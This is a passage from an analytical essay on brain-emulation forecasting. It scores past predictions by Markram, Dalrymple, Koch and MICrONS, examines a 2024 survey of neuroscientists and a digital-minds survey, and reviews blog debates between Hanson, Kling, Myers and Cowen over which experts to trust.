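A response of 6 fits *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, but it fits *a* = 1 and *b* = 6 equally well. If a smell neuron also acts on the middle neuron with a known strength of 1, the first model predicts a response of 3 to the smell and the second predicts 6. Both models fit the original response, but at least one will fail a test of the response to the smell. A real worm has thousands of unknown numbers like *a* and *b*.

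Dalrymple understood this. He planned to switch neurons on and off with light in living worms, many thousands of times, and work out the numbers from how the rest of the nervous system responded. Randi's team later did much the same. But he misjudged how soon the tools would be good enough. Brighter, more sensitive calcium indicators arrived between 2013 and 2015, at about the same time as microscopes fast enough to follow a worm's whole head.

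That left five years before his deadline, which was too short. The same neuron can differ in size and electrical properties from one worm to the next, and according to the Asterisk history, researchers will need recordings from thousands of animals. Few people were collecting them, because the field was small and poorly funded. A forecast today of when the worm will be emulated should therefore depend on how many laboratories are making such recordings, as well as on whether the recordings are possible.

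### MICrONS and the cubic millimetre

In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a five-year, roughly $100 million programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS). Its stated aim was to revolutionise machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain. The teams were to record and map the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex discussed earlier, then use what they learned to build better learning software.

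The data arrived close to schedule. The researchers released the recordings and the map in 2021, and the main papers followed in April 2025. They had recorded about 75,000 neurons and reconstructed a volume with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. The fairest score for this part is "partly met", because both the recording and the proofreading are incomplete.

The papers also report discoveries about how the cortex works. Neurons that respond to similar features of an image are more likely to connect to each other than to other neurons whose branches pass just as close. Some types of inhibitory neuron connect to other cells much more selectively than many researchers had assumed. One team trained an artificial network on the recordings and could then use it to predict how neurons would respond to kinds of video that were not in its training data.

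These results describe rules of wiring and patterns of response, not the brain's algorithms or even half of them. The network that predicts the neurons' responses doesn't show how the neurons compute them. Machine learning changed enormously during those years, but mostly through larger models and more data rather than anything from MICrONS. MICrONS therefore missed its aim of reverse-engineering the algorithms by 2021, although its data may still help somebody do it.

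In Scientific American in 1979, Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimeter of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. MICrONS is also the best test of that remark. The Allen Institute, which helped lead the mapping, now describes the result as something people had long thought impossible.

Crick's remark, like Kurzweil's about the brain's "basic principles", is too vague to score. He was plainly right if he meant that no one could do it with the methods of 1979. If he meant that no one ever would, MICrONS has come close to refuting him, though a strict judge could say it falls short of "exact" and "all". Still, anyone who had treated the remark as a permanent limit would have badly underestimated what 42 years of better microscopes and computers could do.

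Crick went on to ask for two methods he thought more realistic. One would stain all the neurons connected to a chosen neuron, and the other would switch off all the neurons of one type without affecting the others. Neuroscientists now do something close to both, using modified rabies viruses for the first and light-sensitive proteins for the second. Crick gave no dates for these either, but he was a good judge of which tools the field needed.

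Other pessimistic forecasts are just as hard to score. Torsten Wiesel, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on vision, said in 1998 that scientists would need "at least a century, maybe even a millennium" to understand the brain, according to Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*. He can't be proved right before 2098, and even then people would have to agree on what understanding the brain means. Myers's 2012 claim that nobody could preserve more than the outer layer of a human brain was more specific but had no date, and the later work on pig brains is strong evidence against it.

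### Koch's bet

In 1998, Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain, meaning a specific pattern of activity or set of neurons that underlies conscious experience.

They settled the bet in New York in June 2023, at a conference on consciousness. Researchers there presented an experiment designed to test two leading theories against each other, and neither theory's predictions were all correct. Koch agreed that no clear answer had emerged and handed over the wine. He then offered the same bet for another 25 years, and Chalmers accepted.

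The bet's terms were loose, because the two sides could have disagreed about what counted as "clear". Koch could have cited the plentiful evidence of brain regions whose activity accompanies conscious perception. But his opponent had to agree on the result, which made it much harder for Koch to grade his own forecast generously, as Kurzweil did with his. Koch, a leading neuroscientist, overestimated how quickly his own speciality would advance, which bears on forecasts of reverse-engineering. The bet isn't about emulation, because a working copy of a brain would not require anyone to have explained consciousness.

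### The two records compared

| Forecast | Forecaster's field | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crick, 1979: no use asking for the exact wiring and all the firing in a cubic millimetre | Molecular biology, then neuroscience | None | Too vague |
| Wiesel, 1998: understanding the brain will take at least a century | Neuroscience | 2098 or later | Too vague |
| Koch, 1998: a clear neural signature of consciousness | Neuroscience | 2023 | Missed |
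| Markram, 2006: Blue Brain may not be finished in our lifetime | Neuroscience | None | Too vague |
| Markram, 2009: a brain "within 10 years" | Neuroscience | July 2019 | Missed |
| Dalrymple, 2011: the worm solved | Computing, working on the worm | 2020 | Missed |
| Summary of Markram's article, 2012: digital brains may represent one cell or a whole brain | Neuroscience | 2020 | Too vague |
| Markram, 2013: a human brain simulated at the level of cells | Neuroscience | 2023 | Missed |
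| Human Brain Project, 2013: a shared computing infrastructure | Neuroscience and computing | 2023 | Met |
| MICrONS, 2016: wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre | Neuroscience and machine learning | 2021 | Partly met |
| MICrONS, 2016: the brain's algorithms reverse-engineered | Neuroscience and machine learning | 2021 | Missed |
| Koch, 2023: the same bet again | Neuroscience | 2048 | Not yet due |
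| Allen Institute, 2026: fly and zebrafish emulations possible in three to eight years | Neuroscience | 2029–2034 | Not yet due |

Seven of these forecasts are both due and clear enough to score. One came true, one partly came true and five missed. Kurzweil's record on the brain is one out of four. These records are too short to show whether he or the neuroscientists and research projects forecast better. Even if both sets were random samples of independent forecasts, one success in four would be consistent with a true success rate from about 1% to 81%, and one in seven with a rate from below 1% to 58%.

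These forecasts are far from a random sample. Two of the five misses are the same promise by the same man, and two of the other results come from one programme. People remember Markram's forecast because it was bold, expensive and wrong. A neuroscientist who told a colleague in 2009 that it would take far longer than ten years was right, but nobody wrote it down, and the hundreds who signed the open letter don't appear in the table because they named no date. The sample therefore overstates how optimistic neuroscientists are as a group. It also makes pessimists look more careful than they were, since most of them avoided a miss only by making no forecast that anyone could check.

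The table shows that expertise doesn't prevent very large errors. Markram knew far more about neurons than his audience did, but his forecast of how much of a brain his team would simulate was wrong by a factor of many thousands. The two forecasts that wholly or partly succeeded were about building tools and collecting data, while the five that missed were about explaining a brain or reproducing what it does. Kurzweil's one success, that research would begin, fits the same pattern. So few cases only hint at this pattern, but there is a good reason to expect it, because a team can plan how many sections to image but not when it will understand them.

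Someone could compile a less selective record by taking every brain project above a certain size that public funders approved between, say, 2005 and 2016, copying the aims that had target dates from the original grant agreements, and having outsiders score them all. Most of those aims would be much less striking than Markram's, and more of them were probably met.

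## What neuroscientists say when surveyed

Most neuroscientists have never published a date for brain emulation, so the record of past forecasts leaves them out, but a survey can include them. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how brains store long-term memories and when they expected a worm, a mouse and a human to be emulated. The median answer for the human was 2125, about sixty years later than the median of Sandberg's model.

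### Who answered and what dates they gave

The researchers surveyed two groups between August and October 2024. The "engram experts" had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, or on closely related subjects. Members of the second group had an abstract in the 2022, 2023 or 2024 booklet of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

| | Engram experts | COSYNE neuroscientists |
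|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Payment for finishing | $75 | $20 |
| Responses | 33 | 279 |
| Response rate | 12.1% | 7.3% |
| Finished the survey | 25 | 205 |

The COSYNE group made up 89% of respondents, so the overall results are mostly theirs. The emulation questions came in the fifth of six sections, and some people had probably given up by then, so the dates may come from not many more than the 230 people who finished. Few of them can have been emulation specialists, since everyone in the world who works specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*.

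Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation, with behaviour indistinguishable from the original's, would exist for at least one member of each species. These are the medians:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

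Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't necessarily match any one person's answers. About one respondent in ten gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. Respondents were also cautious about the worm. The median respondent gave worm emulation a 10% chance by 2035, while Metaculus forecasters gave it a 33% chance before 2030, though under a different test.

### What a scan would have to capture

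Most survey respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of synapses, rather than molecular details. Yet a majority said that to read out a memory, a scan would have to measure the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. A majority thought that the scan could ignore the arrangement of atoms within them.

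These answers are compatible because the strength of a synapse depends partly on how many receptors it has. A memory could consist of synaptic strengths, and a scanner might still have to count proteins to read it. This is a reason to doubt early forecast dates that assume a wiring diagram alone is enough, but it gives little support to Myers's claim that a scan would have to capture every molecule. Between those extremes, the respondents did not agree on which features matter, and the question covered only memory.

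Respondents also disagreed about whether any scan of a static brain would be enough to read a memory. Of those asked, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed that someone with ideal techniques could read at least one specific memory, such as a password, from a complete snapshot that included the biomolecules. When asked to choose what else might be needed, 46.5% picked recordings of changing brain activity and 43% picked information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

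The researchers then asked respondents for three probabilities involving an animal brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, the method described earlier. They told respondents to assume that the method had worked as well as it possibly could.

| What someone could do in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
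| Emulate the animal, memories included, with recordings only from other members of its species | 40% |
| Emulate it with recordings from its own brain cells as well | 62% |

Emulating an animal with all its memories should be much harder than decoding a few of them, but the first two medians are almost the same. Respondents may have assumed that a preserved brain keeps either all the information in its memories or none of it. The species-wide recordings in the emulation question may also have made up for some of the extra difficulty.

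In *How likely is brain preservation to work?* (2024), McKenzie, who co-wrote the survey, concludes that respondents mainly doubted whether structure is enough without recordings from the same brain. The rise from 40% to 62% supports his reading. He thinks the doubt is probably mistaken, because memories survive cardiac arrest and so must depend on something stable. But when respondents were asked to assume both those recordings and a map as detailed as the critical scale requires, the median respondent still had a 38% doubt, which missing recordings can't explain.

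Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reported the 40% as the probability that "we might one day be able to emulate a human brain". But the question was only whether a perfectly preserved animal brain would, in theory, contain enough information to emulate it. A respondent could say no and still expect someone to emulate a brain after recording its activity. The 40% is also not the share of neuroscientists who think emulation is possible.

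The 62% is hard to reconcile with the dates. At least half the respondents were 90% confident that somebody would have emulated a human by 2200, yet at least half gave no more than a 62% chance that a complete map and recordings would be enough, even in theory. These answers are consistent only if the two halves were different people, with almost nobody between 62% and 90%, or if some respondents had another method in mind. It seems more likely that some respondents answered the date question as if emulation were certain to work eventually, which would make the dates too early.

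### Split opinion and the effect of expertise

Estimates of the probability that anyone could decode memories from a preserved brain had two peaks, near 10% and 75%. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues calculated that if opinion had a single peak, a sample this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The median of 41% therefore falls between the two groups and probably describes few people in either.

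The median is also unstable when respondents fall into two camps. If 51 out of a hundred people answer 10% and the other 49 answer 75%, the median is 10%. If two of the 51 switch to 75%, the median becomes 75%. Anyone who quotes the 41% median should also quote the two peaks in the responses.

Self-rated expertise did not significantly predict these estimates. The correlations (0 means no relationship, 1 or −1 a perfect one) were −0.08 for expertise in memory storage, −0.01 for brain preservation and 0.14 for neural modelling. Age was more strongly correlated with the estimates, and older respondents tended to give lower ones (−0.23).

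This is weaker evidence than it first appears that expertise makes no difference. The engram experts' median was 30%, compared with 50% for the COSYNE group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the survey included at most 33 engram experts, so it could easily have missed a real difference. People who rated themselves more expert in memory storage also gave slightly lower odds of emulating a preserved brain without recordings from it.

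The timing may also have affected the comparison. The engram experts' survey closed on 20 September 2024, and the COSYNE invitations went out on 3 October, the date of the *Nature* issue containing Shiu's fly-brain model. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that this model may have made respondents more optimistic. The expertise results are about decoding memories, so they don't show that experts and non-experts expect emulation at the same time.

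Respondents also guessed what other people would say about decoding. Their guesses correlated at 0.76 with their own answers, so people who gave higher answers tended to expect higher answers from their colleagues. They could still have expected colleagues to differ from them. The correlation would also be strong if people who answered 90% guessed 60% for everyone else and people who answered 10% guessed 30%. But they were all guessing about much the same colleagues, so such different guesses can't all have been right. When a neuroscientist tells a journalist what "most neuroscientists" think about decoding, the claim may mostly reflect their own opinion.

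### Possible biases in the dates

Fewer than one in ten of the people invited responded. This would matter most if emulation enthusiasts were more likely to accept, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. Payment probably also reduced this bias by attracting people with no strong view. When the researchers invited a tenth of the COSYNE group without offering payment, noticeably fewer responded, and the researchers eventually offered everyone money.

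People who quit partway are a bigger worry. Of the 312 respondents, 82 did not finish, and some may have stopped because they found the later questions silly. The researchers found no significant differences in age, education, publications or type of research between finishers and people who stopped after the opening questions, but they did not compare the two groups' views on emulation. If the people who quit were mostly sceptics, the dates are too early. In the most extreme case, none of the 82 reached the date question and all would have answered "never". The true median would then be 68% of the way through the finishers' answers, ordered from earliest to latest, instead of halfway. The researchers have published the responses, so anyone could look up that year.

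The choice of conference could also make the dates too early, because people who model brains for a living may have more faith in models, or too late, because they know how often models fail. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues recommend repeating the survey at broader neuroscience conferences.

Respondents chose from a list of years that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". If everyone rounded to the nearest option, the human median of 2125 could represent any year from 2110 to about 2137. This makes the human date imprecise but doesn't clearly bias it in either direction. A list can also influence people who have never thought about the question. Anyone drawn to the middle of the list would have picked 2075 or 2085, which fall between the worm median and the later human median.

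The demanding definition makes the dates later than they would be for a minimal emulation, which would not need to be able to learn. Respondents may have applied the definition differently, since some commented that "emulation" was ambiguous. They also weren't told what to assume about AI when they gave dates. Someone who imagined human researchers doing all the work would probably have given a later year than someone who expected AI to do most of it.

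The authors' interests could have biased the study in the opposite direction. In the preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, a non-profit that preserves brains, and that Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, which sells a similar service. CryoDAO, a Swiss research association with Kendziorra on its board, funded the study. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of preservation, subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*.

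They would most likely have influenced the answers through the background pages that respondents read before each main set of questions. A favourable account of preservation could raise the probabilities and bring the dates forward. The probabilities matter more to a preservation company than the dates, because its customers can wait in storage until 2125 but have no reason to sign up if revival is impossible. The authors did publish results that don't help their case, including the engram experts' lower estimate. McKenzie's estimate for decoding is above the median, and he suggests that others use the 41% instead.

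### Other groups of experts

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked respondents to count only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed, so an emulated worm would not qualify. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of a digital mind by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

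The digital minds group was mostly thinking of AI, so its 2050 date doesn't show that it expects emulation much sooner than the neuroscientists, whose date was 2125. The group considered brain simulations the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience in principle, at 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But when asked which kind would come first, they gave medians of 50% for machine learning and only 15% for brain simulations. Some respondents explained that scanning and computing were not good enough and that emulation would probably come in the distant future or after AGI. One cited the Human Brain Project's failure to meet its goals.

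The survey has no date for emulation, so its answers allow only a crude estimate. The median chance that nobody ever creates a digital mind was 20%. If brain simulations account for 15 of the remaining 80 percentage points, they make up about 19% of the cases in which a digital mind is created. Applying that share to the 50% chance of a digital mind by 2050 gives about a 9% chance that the first one is a brain simulation created by then. This is probably too high, because respondents expected emulation to come late. It also leaves out any emulation that arrives after a conscious AI.

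A small change in the question can matter. On the Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, 429 forecasters gave emulation a 1.5% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence, a tenth of the 15% above. An AI system could be very intelligent without feeling anything, so AI could reach human-level intelligence first and emulation could still produce the first conscious machine.

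Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Most had some connection to communities that take the idea seriously, such as effective altruism and LessWrong. This would tend to make the dates too early. The overall figure also depends on the mix of professions in the sample. The median probability given to a digital mind by 2040 was 50% among specialists in AI research and policy, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

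These respondents also had trouble guessing what their peers would say. The AI specialists' average guess for their own group's median was 32%, but the actual median was 50%. The forecasters guessed about 30% for theirs, twice the actual median.

The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026) presents the views of six of the institute's brain researchers at MIT. Two are professors, one is a postdoctoral fellow and three are doctoral students. None gives a date for human emulation, and the only timeline in the article is 10 to 15 years to map a mouse brain. Five of the six work in two laboratories, so they are not a representative sample of neuroscientists, or even of those at MIT.

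Their reasons are more useful than a count of who is for and against. Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible, but says researchers would have to model a whole brain without knowing what most of its circuits do. Jeffrey Brown points out that nobody agrees on how accurate a model has to be. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it, partly because a map of every neuron would still not explain why people have feelings. Caitlin Lienkaemper doubts that anyone could tell whether a simulated brain was conscious. These last two objections would still stand after a successful emulation, so they cast doubt on uploading as a way to survive but give no reason to expect emulation later.

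Another of the six, Davy Deng, says that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole-brain emulation, while people in Boston tend to look suspicious. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a panel's answers could depend a good deal on where the organisers recruit.

A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute is more optimistic. It describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and claims that scientists now see it as a matter of "when, not if". A communications specialist wrote it to present the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which a researcher at the institute co-wrote. Nobody polled scientists for the article. Its estimate of three to eight years for a fly or zebrafish is the same as Schons's, so the two probably reflect a single opinion.

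The 2024 survey doesn't support "when, not if" as a description of what neuroscientists in general think. Its median respondent gave human emulation only a 10% chance by 2075, almost five decades after the Allen article appeared. The gap is just as wide for small animals. The article predicts that flies and zebrafish will be emulated by about 2034, eleven years before the survey's median date for the worm, which has far fewer neurons. People who choose to work on emulation are probably more hopeful about it than other neuroscientists. They may also count a model as an emulation even if an observer could still tell it from the animal.

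### Why averaging the dates would mislead

AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes an older survey, published in 2005, in which William Bainbridge questioned 26 technology experts who had contributed to reports on converging technologies. The median year they gave for having the knowledge and computing power to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085. Actually building one could take years longer, and such a machine would not have to copy any particular person.

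| Group | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 26 technology experts, published 2005 (AI Impacts) | The means exist to build a machine equivalent to a human brain | Median 2085 |
| 312 neuroscientists, 2024 (Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues) | An emulation that behaves indistinguishably from a human | Median 2125 |
| 67 digital minds respondents, 2025 (Caviola and Saad) | Any conscious computer system with human-level welfare capacity | 50% by 2050 |
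| Article based on an expert report, 2026 (Allen Institute) | A human brain emulation | "A few decades" |
| Six MIT researchers, 2026 (McGovern Institute) | Uploading a person's consciousness | No date |

The average of 2085, 2125 and 2050 is about 2087, but nobody has predicted that anything in particular will happen then. The dates don't even conflict, because the events are different. A conscious human emulation would be one kind of digital mind, so for any given year

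P(digital mind) ≥ P(human emulation) × P(the emulation is conscious)

The neuroscientists gave a 10% chance of human emulation by 2075. Multiplying that by the digital minds group's 88%, used as a rough chance that the emulation would be conscious, gives a minimum of about 9%. The digital minds group's own figure for 2075 would be between 50% and 65%, which is far higher. One person could hold both views by expecting conscious AI this century and human emulation in the next.

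The neuroscientists also answered in a different form, giving a year for a stated probability, while respondents to Caviola and Saad's *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025) gave probabilities for stated years. People don't always answer the two kinds of question consistently. Years are also hard to average, even within a single survey, because some respondents answer "never". A median can count "never" as later than every year given, but a mean has to leave those answers out, which makes the date too early.

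A forecaster combining sources should choose one event and one date, then average the probabilities. For human emulation by 2075, the survey gives 10% and Sandberg's model gives slightly over 50%, counting the runs in which emulation never arrives. Their equally weighted average is about 30%. This assumes that both use the same definition of emulation, which is doubtful, since Sandberg's model did not require anyone to test the copy's behaviour. Equal weights also give one researcher's model as much influence as the answers of more than 200 neuroscientists, and the forecaster has to decide whether that is justified.

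## The dispute over who may judge

Anyone comparing a neuroscientist's predicted date for brain emulation with a modeller's has to decide who counts as an authority on the subject. Economists, biologists and physicists have argued about this since at least 2008, mostly on blogs. None of the main participants had ever tried to emulate a brain. They often dismissed one another as ignorant, but several also gave reasons for trusting one kind of expert over another.

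### Kling and Hanson on deference

Kling (2008) wrote that nobody could build a brain emulator, because a brain depends on all the physical experiences of its body. He had told Hanson this in person but had not persuaded him. Hanson expected emulation to lead to a singularity, a jump in economic growth to at least sixty times its present rate. One reader, Ajay, blamed such forecasts on "scientific illiterates". Another, William Newman, called Hanson a polymath and asked who, besides Ajay, was qualified to have an informed opinion. Ajay answered that qualifications had nothing to do with it. He thought the forecasts were plainly wrong and concluded from this that the people who made them must be illiterate. By that reasoning, no expert's support could count in favour of a singularity, because anyone who predicted one would no longer be considered an expert.

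In 2009 Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that economists should listen more to technologists about which technologies will be feasible and at what cost, and that technologists should listen more to economists about how those technologies will affect society. His example was Martin Ford, a software executive who had written a book on automation. Hanson agreed with Ford that machines might eventually do almost all jobs, a possibility most economists ignored. But he thought Ford was wrong to expect the economy to collapse for lack of customers, and told him to learn some economics or listen to some economists. Hanson (2009) likewise complained in *The economics of brain emulations* that technologists foresee a technology in some detail and then use amateur intuitions to predict its social effects. He did not object to contrarians trying to persuade specialists, as long as they first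 understood the standard view.

Hanson had named Kling as one of the economists who trusted their own intuitions about technology. Kling replied on Econlib that he tries not to argue from authority. When he cites economic theory, he wants to explain why it is convincing, not to make people shut up and listen. He had formed his view of artificial intelligence by reading books about it, and had found a pattern of errors in Kurzweil's predictions. Hanson then asked him whether he deferred on any subject to people who had studied it more, even when he didn't understand their reasons.

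Kling said that AI experts seemed to him as ignorant as climate scientists. He didn't claim to know more than they did, but he had less confidence in their knowledge than they had, and he took "a position that is robust if they turn out to be wrong".

This is a reasonable attitude to overconfident experts, but it doesn't support Kling's conclusion that the work will be very difficult. If the experts know little, emulation could come later or sooner than they expect, so a forecaster should widen the range of dates in both directions. Kling's separate reason for favouring later dates was that human intelligence consists mostly of tacit knowledge, which nobody can design from the top down. That reason is weaker now that AI systems have acquired a good deal of tacit skill by learning from examples. His comparison with climate scientists doesn't help his case either, because their main forecast,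 that the world would go on warming, has come true.

Kling's readers divided over whether he should have deferred. Zac Gochenour pointed out that people become authorities because some conclusions take years of study to understand, and asked how much weight Kling would give to someone who had read a few books on economics. Daniel Kuehn turned one of Kling's favourite economists against him. Friedrich Hayek had warned planners not to assume they know more than the people who deal with a matter every day, and Kuehn thought Hanson was asking for no more than that. On the other side, a specialist in medical laboratory testing wrote that he could perhaps predict his own field in 2020 but not in 2050. He remembered experts in the 1970s promising that PCR, a method of copying DNA, would replace bacterial cultures, which it had done for only two diseases. (He must have the decade wrong, since Kary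 Mullis invented PCR in 1983.)

A reader called TomB made the most useful distinction, arguing that an expert's conclusion deserves deference only as far as it rests on the expert's own subject. A software engineer may know what algorithms can do, but his opinion on what it takes to emulate a brain deserves no deference, and an economist may be better than either at judging a forecast built on uncertain assumptions. Hanson's rule is incomplete because it doesn't specify which technologists to listen to. Tom West, another reader, recalled an AI professor who called whole-brain emulation the speciality of people who had read too much science fiction when young. If most AI researchers felt that way, an economist who deferred to them would have agreed with Kling.

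### What Myers was qualified to reject

Myers wrote his first attack on Kurzweil in August 2010 after reading a press report, and Kurzweil complained that Myers was judging a talk he had not heard. The complaint had some merit, since by Kurzweil's account the report had misstated both his predicted date and his argument about the genome. But Myers also rejected Kurzweil's claims after reading them in Kurzweil's own words.

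Myers taught biology at the University of Minnesota, Morris, and had worked on the development of the nervous system, which qualified him to reject the idea that the genome contains the brain's design. When he wrote that biologists understood only a tiny fraction of the interactions between cells that form a brain, he was reporting the state of his own field, and Kurzweil had no comparable knowledge with which to dispute this. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers also claimed to understand information theory better than Kurzweil. A career in biology doesn't establish that, and the claim matters because whether the genome limits the information in the design is partly a question of mathematics.

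Myers's best objection required no expertise in biology. He wrote that Kurzweil had no measure of how much people knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning it, so "exponential" growth could not yield a date. A penny in the bank also grows exponentially, but it won't become a million dollars in twenty years, which would require growth of about 150% a year.

Myers also made his own forecast, guaranteeing that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer an unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of what the protein does. He was right. But in the same passage, he had listed predicting how a protein folds as an essential first step that nobody had solved. In November 2020 AlphaFold, a system built by the AI company DeepMind, predicted most of the protein shapes in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could.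 Myers's knowledge of which steps were missing was valuable, but it didn't mean that he, or any biologist, could tell how soon software would complete one of them.

In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, the neurologist Steven Novella agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil, because Kurzweil didn't seem to understand how brains develop. He advised Kurzweil to check his ideas with "some actual neuroscientists". But Novella also thought Myers was too harsh and gave Kurzweil too little credit on technological trends.

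Kurzweil could have answered the advice to ask a neuroscientist by citing Terrence Sejnowski, who, according to the press report, had accepted his estimate of a million lines of code. Myers replied only that he was very disappointed in Sejnowski. The advice is therefore incomplete without some way of choosing which neuroscientist to ask.

Novella refused to guess a date. He argued that nobody yet knows how complex the problem is, so predicting how long it will take is "utter folly". He still expected researchers to succeed eventually, and even to make an artificial brain. The three men therefore disagreed more about whether anyone was entitled to predict a date than about whether the brain would be reverse-engineered.

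### LessWrong readers on a biologist's ridicule

In 2012, readers of *PZ Myers on the Infeasibility of Whole Brain Emulation* had to decide how far to trust an expert who seemed right about some things and wrong about others. One reader stressed that Myers worked with preserved brains every day and would have loved to preserve them perfectly, so when he called it impossible he was expressing annoyance, not enjoying his scepticism. This is a good reason to believe what he reported about the methods he had used, but weaker evidence about methods he hadn't used, as later work on pig brains showed.

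The blogger whom Myers had been answering joined the discussion. He had recommended Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap to Myers, who said he had read it. The blogger thought Myers had missed the pages on levels of detail and on simulating a body and its surroundings, which dealt with two of Myers's main objections. Other readers accepted Myers's account of fixation but rejected his claim that nobody could speed up an emulation. One suspected that Myers couldn't back down, because he mostly used his blog to fight creationists and would lose face by admitting a mistake.

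Some readers tried to settle the matter by status alone. One objected that Myers was no expert on intelligent machines, and another pointed out that most people on LessWrong weren't either. Someone else called Myers a smart guy who was "no wiser outside the laboratory", but withdrew the remark after a reader complained that it was a status move with no content.

Another commenter cited the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who held that a distinguished elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. A commenter on Kling's post had described a similar rule as an old saying among engineers. The rule lets an optimist accept every favourable expert opinion and ignore every unfavourable one. A LessWrong reader replied that he tried to be careful about rules that confirmed what he wanted to believe.

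In a separate exchange on the site, one reader took ridicule from Myers, a professional biologist, as some evidence that the roadmap was overconfident. Another replied that argument "screens off" authority. Myers had stated his reasons, and the one about speed rested on a mistake about computing, so his reputation as a biologist gave it no extra weight.

### Cowen, Hanson and Jones

The economist Tyler Cowen gave the plainest case for deferring to neuroscientists in Marginal Revolution's *Do I think Robin Hanson’s “Age of Em” actually will happen?* (2016). His answer was no. The neuroscientists he knew had never mentioned a future run by ems, Hanson's word for emulated people, and the profession as a whole seemed unconvinced and mostly wasn't thinking about it. People who predicted ems claimed expertise in several neighbouring fields, such as physics and computer science. Cowen thought that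 claiming more fields does not make anyone more likely to be right unless they can convince the specialists in those fields. He also noticed that they shared an early love of science fiction. (A reader had already answered that remark in 2009, when West repeated his professor's joke. It was probably true, he wrote, but it didn't mean they were wrong.)

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he was "happy to accept neuroscientist expertise", but mainly on how hard it is to scan brain cells and model them on computers. He thought Cowen's friends were silent for social reasons, because academics don't like to give opinions they can't support with academic evidence, or to speak seriously about topics "not yet authorized by the proper prestigious people". His commenters added that experts have reputations to lose if a speculation fails, that their employers pay them to solve immediate problems,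 and that they know so many of the difficulties that they may come to assume nobody will ever overcome them all.

The neuroscientist Daniel Levitin then supported Hanson in a comment on Overcoming Bias. Levitin had reviewed the book in the Wall Street Journal, and Cowen had quoted the review's praise. Levitin wrote that emulation was a matter of when, not if, that most neuroscientists would probably agree, and that he had quibbled only about the time scale. He also hoped it would happen in his lifetime.

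In the 2024 survey, neuroscientists' median date for human emulation was 2125. Their silence about emulation at lunch had therefore been a fair sign that they didn't expect it soon, but a poor sign that they thought it impossible. Hanson's concession was also narrower than it looks, because it doesn't cover whether modelling cells is enough or whether anyone can get a copy to work without understanding it. Many specialists would object on those points.

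Cowen proposed a further judge, market prices, which Hanson himself trusts. If ems were coming, Cowen expected them to affect prices already, including those of 100-year bonds, and he saw no sign of it. The test is too weak to settle much. Suppose such a bond pays 5% a year and market rates are also 5%. Everything it pays after the first 50 years then makes up only

1 / 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 9%

of its price. If investors thought there was a 20% chance that ems would arrive in 50 years and make all the later payments worthless, they would pay less than 2% less for the bond. At 3%, closer to the rates of 2016, they would pay less than 5% less. Nobody could pick out an effect of that size among all the other things that move bond prices. A commenter on Hanson's blog added that investors had not caught up with the internet even in 1993, although the engineer Vannevar Bush had foreseen something like it decades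 earlier. He also admitted that most visionaries are cranks and that nobody knows how to tell which ones to believe.

Hanson's argument with Richard Jones was partly about what counts as an appeal to authority. In reviewing *The Age of Em*, Jones doubted, by Hanson's account, that anthropologists could describe foragers, that economics would survive big changes in technology, or that ordinary design principles applied to brains. Hanson answered that he would rather rely on the experts in each field than on Jones's "generic skepticism". Jones complained on Twitter that Hanson preferred to argue from authority rather than engage with the substance, and pointed to more than 4,000 words of technical argument he had written about uploading. Hanson replied in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that these arguments, which he counted at 4,400 words, were still generic.

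Hanson called Jones's argument "generic", meaning that it would apply equally to things people have already achieved, such as replacing organs. This is a fair test of a sceptical argument, but it can't excuse anyone from engaging with the details, because Hanson had to read Jones's case closely to apply it. Jones's complaint was justified when he made it, and Hanson then partly answered it by replying point by point.

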